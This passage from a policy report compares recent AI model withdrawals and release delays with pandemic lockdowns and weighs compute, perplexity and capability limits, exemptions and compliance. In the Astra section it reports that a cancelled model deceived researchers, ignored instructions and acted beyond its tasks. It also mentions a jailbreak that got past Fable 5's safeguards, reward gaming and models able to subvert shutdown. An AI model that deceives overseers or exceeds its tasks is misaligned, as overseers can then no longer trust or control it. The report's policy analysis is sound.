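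It is unclear how much the classifier influenced the government's decision. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risk that the models would reach the wrong users). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and staff for joint research. These promises may have mattered more than the classifier, since officials had complained as much about the company's attitude as about the bypass.

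A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have paused access in the 90 minutes it reportedly had. It almost certainly could not have produced a well-tested classifier in that time, though it might have managed a cruder block that stopped even more legitimate work.

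Access was also only partly restored at first. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's cases are useful comparisons because they differ in who decided and in whether customers already had the model.

| Model | Who decided | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
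|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | OpenAI | One version of the model, for everyone | Permanently, after about four days in use | The previous version |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | US government ordered a ban on foreigners; Anthropic extended it to everyone | All access | Almost 19 days | Anthropic's other models |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | The same | All customer access | Two weeks for approved US organisations, longer for some partners | Anthropic's other models |
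| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release | 13 days | A preview for about 20 organisations; existing models |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI | Some training and internal use, then public access to the strongest cyber features | A large training run restarted on 28 August | The rest of the model, after its release in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | The planned release | Permanently; a successor came out 50 days later | GPT-6 Astra and other released models |

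The rollback of GPT-4o was the simplest case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company first changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

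OpenAI did not need to sort its users, because the fault was in the update and affected all of them. It could also act quickly, because a working earlier version was ready and few people could have come to depend on a four-day-old update. But OpenAI failed to catch the fault before release. The update had done well in its standard tests, and although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

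### GPT-5.6: a limit before anyone had access

The government's concern about Fable 5 soon extended to OpenAI. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

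GPT-5.6 was delayed although no one had reported a flaw in it. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the strongest version could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own in those tests, so OpenAI placed it below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The delay was therefore like the quarantine at Ragusa, which did not depend on signs of illness.

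The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the administration approved customers case by case and wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats. OpenAI could easily restrict access because nobody had it yet. It only had to admit a few organisations, whereas Anthropic would have had to find and remove an unknown number of people from a vast group of existing users.

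During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. A small group of trusted organisations can show fairly well whether the safeguards hinder legitimate work. They reveal less about misuse because they are the customers least likely to attempt it, so OpenAI also relied on outside experts and automated attacks. CAISI ran its own tests before the general launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July.

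Who made the decision is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and objected to this process becoming the norm. But a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that the government had neither required nor granted permission. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI received it less than two weeks after the government had effectively shut down a competitor's best models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not cooperate.

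### Astra: one feature limited, one model cancelled

OpenAI voluntarily slowed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The halt affected development as well as deployment. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

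When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and let everyone else use the rest of the model. It had announced this plan in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic had attempted a similar split by selling one model in two versions. Such a split depends on the safeguards that separate the dangerous features from the others, and Amazon's researchers had got past those safeguards in Fable 5.

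On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

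GPT-6.1 Astra could exceed its instructions even when a careful customer gave it an innocent task, so screening users would not have solved the problem. Every user would have received the same fault, as with the GPT-4o update, and withholding the whole model was the natural response. With Fable 5, by contrast, the fear was that a malicious person would misuse the model, so excluding that person or blocking the request could help.

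Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI's threshold was too high or too low.

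Customers probably lost little when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improvement. On a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

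Releasing a successor does not prove that OpenAI had found the cause of the earlier faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new model, has a section on one form of deception. But Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove it. He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold outside those tests.

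### What testing before release can miss

Holding a model back disrupts customers less than withdrawing it, but it only helps with dangers that someone notices before release. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a new bypass within two days.

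More bypasses are likely. Anthropic believes no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned on 12 June that withdrawing every model with a narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases. If a model counts as dangerous whenever anyone can jailbreak it, every frontier model would count as dangerous, and a policy meant to withdraw particular models would halt them all.

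The administration answered that it was not worried about other models, because they were less capable than Mythos. An official told Axios that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. Officials first applied this standard to GPT-5.6, without evidence of any specific fault in it. By the end of June 2026, the government was treating a whole class of models as suspect because of their capability, although it halted them only one at a time.

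## What would a halt on a whole class of AI cover, and what would it exempt?

The most detailed proposals for a class-wide halt would stop companies from training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, so hospitals, power companies and ordinary users would need few exemptions. The difficult exemptions are for people with good reasons to train or run the most capable systems, such as defending computer networks or studying AI safety. One such exempt project could carry more risk than all the projects the halt stops.

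A stay-at-home order can apply to everyone in California, but an order to halt AI has to specify which systems it covers. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested several ways to do that.

| Class defined by | Example of a rule | When officials could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | No new data centres | Before construction |
| Training compute | No training run above a set number of operations | Before training |
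| Pretraining loss | No model that predicts text better than a set level | During training |
| Measured capability | No model that passes a given test of hacking skill | Once there is a model to test |
| Listed traits | No system that can automate AI research | Once someone shows that a system has the trait |
| Intended use | No AI for a listed purpose | Once someone declares or reveals the purpose |

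### A limit on training compute

The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that most proposed treaties on AI safety use training compute to define the systems they cover, and generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A company can estimate it before training starts, so nobody has to show first that the model would be dangerous.

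Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that compute is only a proxy for risk. They still prefer it to tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a pause, because such tests miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. They would use broad tests of ability to adjust the compute threshold, lowering it if a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

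*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI that is much better than people at all intellectual tasks. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

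The limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about four and five times that much compute, respectively. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The drawback is that a limit this low would apply to far more than the leading companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 12 days.

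Anthropic's figures for its own models show how much the choice of compute threshold matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also attributes the figure to him. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that many of the models used far less and that people tend to overestimate the compute involved, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

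A threshold of 10^26 operations, the level at which a former US executive order required companies to report their models, would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. The limit in the draft agreement is 100 times lower, at 10^24. A hypothetical model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the old US threshold but use 50 times the proposed limit.

That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers could fit the same model under the 10^24 limit after about three and a half years at the slowest rate, or just under a year at the fastest.

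For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors would check that permitted mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research. Without these restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and a dangerous model might eventually need only an ordinary computer.

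### Why the halt would apply to training and not to use

It is much easier to stop people training a model than to stop them using it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An authority can concentrate on large data centres if it wants to prevent large training runs, but to stop people running a model it has to worry about every small cluster that could hold a copy.

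Unlike a stay-at-home order, which restricts people already living in a place, the proposed halt on training would not restrict models that already exist. If governments adopted the agreement tomorrow, Claude Fable 5 and the models that attacked Hugging Face could stay in use. The halt would not reduce the harm those models can do now, so companies would still need bans, classifiers and withdrawals.

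The proposal assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, or if a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. They wrote in 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Someone who thinks that current models already meet either condition would have to argue for a halt that also covers their use.

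### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much computing it takes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

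Loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in the text

Perplexity = e^loss

A better model has a lower loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, which uses internal code kept out of training. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

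Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would cross a limit only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

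Perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain, its compute falls, but its model's loss still reflects the improvement. For that reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone, in comments collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

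But perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to problems. Kaplan's figures show how much this can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would barely have constrained OpenAI over that period.

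Kaplan also warns that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. Under the limit, companies could therefore keep making models more capable, possibly by a more dangerous method.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the capability of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially if a cap made companies concentrate on the later stages of training, which could make progress faster than estimated.

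A limit on loss per token would also be hard to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8. A rule against average losses below 0.9 would allow the first model and forbid the second.

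Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but it would not address Kaplan's objection that each company tests its models on its own private code, which may be easier or harder to predict than another company's. Companies could agree on a shared test, but a cap would give them a reason to do badly on it, and Kaplan considers the measure easy to game.

These objections count against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. He also wrote of "other measurements" but did not settle which to use. A limit on both pretraining loss and tested capability would cover more of what makes a model powerful.

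### Capabilities and listed traits

A halt based on measured capability comes closest to what people fear about AI. The US government moved towards one when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of the model's abilities. But developers have to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a developer could pass the limit before noticing. Capability tests are therefore better suited to halting a model's release than its training.

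The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that has not become law, relies on definitions and listed traits to set its scope. Their September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

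Small changes in wording could greatly change what the ban covers. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. According to Cappelletti, the bill's definition requires abilities that exceed human ones. A model that was as good as people at most tasks but no better would be banned only under the first definition. Both definitions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs otherwise.

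The bill also forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and having any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

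Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that these traits describe AI already in use. The sponsors' own announcement supports that reading, since they wrote in it that today's models can do both things. Outside evidence on the first trait comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

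Because the bill covers possession as well as development, it could make some existing models illegal, whereas Scher and colleagues would leave them running. The sponsors may intend something milder for certain systems. Under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and separately the destruction of superintelligence. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by removing its dangerous capabilities. That would be difficult, since the usual training methods leave the underlying ability in place.

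Casar has also called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That bill would still need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining. A definition that included any AI assistance would cover ordinary software work, because AI already helps with so much programming.

### Infrastructure and intended use

Sanders had introduced a simpler measure in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Officials can easily see whether someone is putting up a large building. But a company could keep training models in the data centres it has, while a hospital group that wanted new computers for its records might have to wait.

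A halt could also cover the production of new AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider this relatively easy to verify because only dozens of highly advanced factories make such chips. Existing chips would stay in use, and Barnett and colleagues expected AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so each year of delay would leave companies with far more chips to train on and make the halt less effective.

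Intended use is a poor way to define the halted class, because the same general-purpose model can help a nurse write a letter and a criminal write malware. Intended use is more helpful for deciding what to exempt. Scher and colleagues explicitly allow AI built for one application, such as self-driving cars, because a system that can only drive is unlikely to become a general superintelligence.

### What a halt would have to monitor

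Whichever definition governments chose, a halt on training would require them to know where AI chips are, who is receiving new ones and whether large data centres are using them for training. They would also need some knowledge of AI research. If dangerous models already existed, governments would have to monitor the use of those models as well.

Barnett and colleagues judge that some measures are possible now, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Features built into chips to report their location or block forbidden work still lack working prototypes. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers entirely, but say this may not be possible if powerful models have spread widely or need very little computing power.

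The draft agreement has its own exemption by size, which would allow up to 16 H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, to be kept together outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22, the level at which a training run needs approval. The exemption is therefore fairly safe if one group works alone at current training efficiency, but less safe if training becomes more efficient or many groups combine their chips.

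### What the exemptions of 2020 cost

Governments in 2020 decided which work to exempt from lockdowns based on what society needed. California used a federal list of critical sectors, and Italy closed businesses except those in listed industries. Neither government started from where infection was most likely. A lorry driver alone in a cab and a worker on a crowded meat-packing line both kept the food supply going, but their chances of catching the virus were very different.

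Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic among Californians 18–65 years of age*, found that deaths among working-age adults in California were a little over 20% above the expected level, while deaths among food and agricultural workers were almost 40% above it. Some of this difference probably came from crowded housing and poverty rather than from going to work.

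*Lockdown, essential sectors, and Covid-19* (Di Porto, Naticchioni and Scrutinio, 2022) found that Italian areas with more essential workers per square kilometre recorded more new cases after the government closed other businesses. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of essential workers, a typical difference between areas, was associated with about one extra case a day for every 100,000 residents. These areas also differ from others in other ways, but the result suggests that the exemptions raised the risk of infection for whole communities as well as for the exempt workers.

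A lockdown can still work with exemptions, provided they are small enough. With an R0 of 3, as in the earlier example, contacts have to fall by 67%, to a third of their normal level. Suppose that non-exempt contacts fall by 80% and exempt contacts do not fall at all. If x is the exempt share of normal contacts, then:

x + 0.2 × (1 − x) ≤ 1/3

This gives x ≤ 1/6, so exempt activity can make up at most about 17% of normal contacts. Other assumptions change the limit considerably.

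| Fall in non-exempt contacts | Fall in exempt contacts | Largest exempt share |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 5% |
| 80% | None | 17% |
| 90% | None | 26% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |

Making exempt work safer can therefore help more than tightening the rules for everyone else. In this example, masks and distancing that halved the risk of exempt contacts would raise the limit from 17% to 44%. Knock and colleagues estimate that England's first lockdown cut R by about 76%, more than the example requires, although hospitals, supermarkets and many other workplaces stayed open.

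### Why the same sum does not work for AI

The calculation assumes that every contact carries about the same risk, which is only roughly true of a respiratory disease and would be badly wrong for AI. A country might have 100 AI projects, of which 99 carry one unit of risk each and one, a project to build the most capable hacking system possible, carries 901. If the government exempted the hacking project and halted the other 99, it would remove only 9.9% of the risk, whereas halting the hacking project and any nine others would remove 91%.

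A single exemption can be more dangerous than a long list of them. A thousand hospitals that each use a small model to read X-rays, for example, may add almost nothing to the danger that a halt is meant to prevent. Officials would have to assess the risk of each exempt system, including what it could do if someone stole it or used it for another purpose.

Another difference is that a lockdown can work by reducing contact below a threshold, without ending it. There is no such threshold for a catastrophe caused by a single AI system, because one project going wrong could cause it. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million AI chips and governments exempted 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could be enough to train a frontier model.

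### Candidates for an AI exemption

Medical and infrastructure uses have the strongest claim to an exemption, but they would seldom need one under a halt on training, because a hospital or power company could keep the model it already had. It would give up improvements, which could matter a great deal in medicine, though officials might still permit narrow models for tasks such as reading scans. A halt on use would be much more disruptive, and officials would have to exempt particular customers, as the US government did with Mythos 5.

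Cyber-defence is a harder case, because defenders need much the same abilities as attackers. In 2020, supermarket staff were exempt from stay-at-home orders but often had to take extra precautions, such as wearing masks and keeping their distance. Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead gave trusted defenders a model with fewer safeguards, so it depended on their own security and honesty.

If attackers could use open-weight models, defenders would be worse off without access to existing models, which is a good reason to let defenders keep them during a halt. It is a weaker reason to let defenders train new ones, because a halt that also stopped attackers from getting better models would reduce the need for better defences. If the halt failed to stop attackers, defenders would have a much stronger case for training new models.

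An exemption for safety research seems natural, since one purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to make AI safer. Much of this research can use existing models. But some of it involves giving a model dangerous tasks or weakening its safeguards to see what it will do, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most exemptions for safety research would probably have covered those tests.

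Some researchers would go further and use more advanced AI to work out how to control its successors. Scher and colleagues oppose basing a plan on this. They argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. An exemption could allow closely supervised experiments on existing models but forbid training more capable ones. Companies would have an incentive to describe ordinary development as safety research, so officials would need to check what a project trained as well as its stated aim.

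National security is the exemption governments are most likely to demand for themselves. Barnett warns that states may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let them be tracked. Their rivals could not then confirm that those chips were not training a forbidden model. A military exemption could also cover some of the largest and most capable systems, including ones designed to cause harm. An exempt programme large enough to train a frontier model needs at least as much outside inspection as the projects the halt stops, but a government would want the exemption mainly to avoid that inspection.

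## Would an AI halt be obeyed, and what harm would it do?

A halt on training the most capable models would probably be easier to enforce than a stay-at-home order, because it would apply to far fewer parties. But a single developer that broke it could undo most of the benefit, and would gain far more than anyone gains by leaving home during a lockdown. The harm from a halt would depend mainly on whether people could keep using the models they already had. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, programmers switched to another model and got about as much done, but nobody has measured what would happen if they had nothing to switch to.

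### A few companies instead of millions of people

A stay-at-home order works only if millions of people cooperate, and the police cannot watch them all. A halt on frontier training needs the cooperation of the leading developers, the owners of large data centres and the companies that make AI chips. Inspectors could visit every large site. Hosted models are also easy to switch off. In June 2026, one company withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people within five hours of receiving a government letter. More than a billion people use AI, but none of them had to agree to the withdrawal.

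The number of organisations inspectors would have to watch depends on where governments set the limit. Under the proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, they would have to watch many more than the handful at the frontier.

When there are few parties, each one matters more. A lockdown can succeed even if one household in ten ignores it, but if the danger is a single catastrophic AI system, a halt succeeds only if everyone capable of building that system complies. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%. With 100 developers, it is less than 1%. The chances would not actually be independent, because one developer's breach would give the others a reason to stop complying.

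Competition also raises the reward for cheating. Someone who slips out during a lockdown gains an evening with friends whether or not the neighbours stay home. A developer that keeps training while its rivals obey a halt could take their customers and, if AI speeds up AI research, gain a lead that they never make up.

### Would rivals keep to a halt?

People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this description may make the problem look harder than it is. If a race could kill everyone, a country might prefer to wait as long as its rival waits too.

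In Carlsmith's example, two countries could build superintelligence. One puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at zero. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win if both race. The table gives the expected value of each choice to that country.

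| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 16 = 33 |

The country should match its rival, whether the rival waits or races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side mainly needs assurance that the other will wait, so reliable inspection might be enough to sustain a halt.

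However, the result depends on the values chosen. If the country values a shared future at only 50, waiting is worth 45 even when its rival waits, less than the 50 it expects from racing. It will then race whatever its rival does, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The same happens if its leaders think the risk of extinction is tiny. An agreement would then need both inspection and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

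Leading developers have spoken as if they were in a stag hunt. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI expected coordination, including slower frontier development, to become more important. On 28 July, staff at several companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), its signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

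Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

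The staff statement asks for the means to slow down if necessary, but doesn't commit anyone to doing so. A conditional offer also requires nothing of a company until someone can verify that its rivals have stopped. Still, the offers make it harder for any one company to refuse inspection by citing its rivals' unwillingness. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for others, at least when the delay is only weeks.

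### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied case of people evading an AI halt began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI had responded to them. ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries, so researchers could compare programmers who had lost it with those who had not.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare the change in Italian users' activity with the change in Austria and France over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences common to all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

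That figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not measurably change, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this analysis with a larger one in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. The new analysis covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. One exception was that users became about a third less likely to close an issue, which is a reported bug or task.

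In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something. This may be because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers at the time and beginners were slow to notice, or because it distracted them.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months and found a clearer loss. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, and estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the earlier finding. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because software projects go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. Lasting effects have time to appear over a longer period, but other differences between the countries are also more likely to affect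 the results. Together, the studies suggest a brief disruption and perhaps a modest lasting loss.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes research that used the share prices of Italian firms to assess the ban, and presents the ban as harmful to business. Share prices reflect what investors expected firms to lose, which may differ from what the firms actually lost.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher, on an index from 0 to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from searches in other EU countries. Over the week, the average rise was about 21 points. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly a tenth through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but barely changed through ordinary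 ones.

People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Programmers also had less need to evade the ban than the searches might suggest, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Italy's ban covered one product in one country, so we can learn little from it about a halt on every model everywhere.

### What programmers lost with Fable 5

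Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide in June 2026, so users could not get around the withdrawal with a VPN. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8. Hua measured their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and whether someone merged them within seven days.

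In the three days when Fable 5 was first available, 82.3% of these developers' pull requests named it. During the suspension the share fell to 0.9%, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval -1.4 to 4.3). The developers did not slow down either, each opening about 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension. Many did not return to Fable 5 when it came back, and only 26.9% of their pull requests then named it.

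This is good evidence that the withdrawal did little damage to routine programming, but the measure is crude. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them had merged 95% themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 existed, so the rate had little room to rise. Merge rates also cannot show whether a stronger model would have let someone attempt a harder project.

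The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days and had a close substitute. Losing every model would leave no such substitute, and people who open five pull requests a day with an AI assistant may be unable to write that much code by hand.

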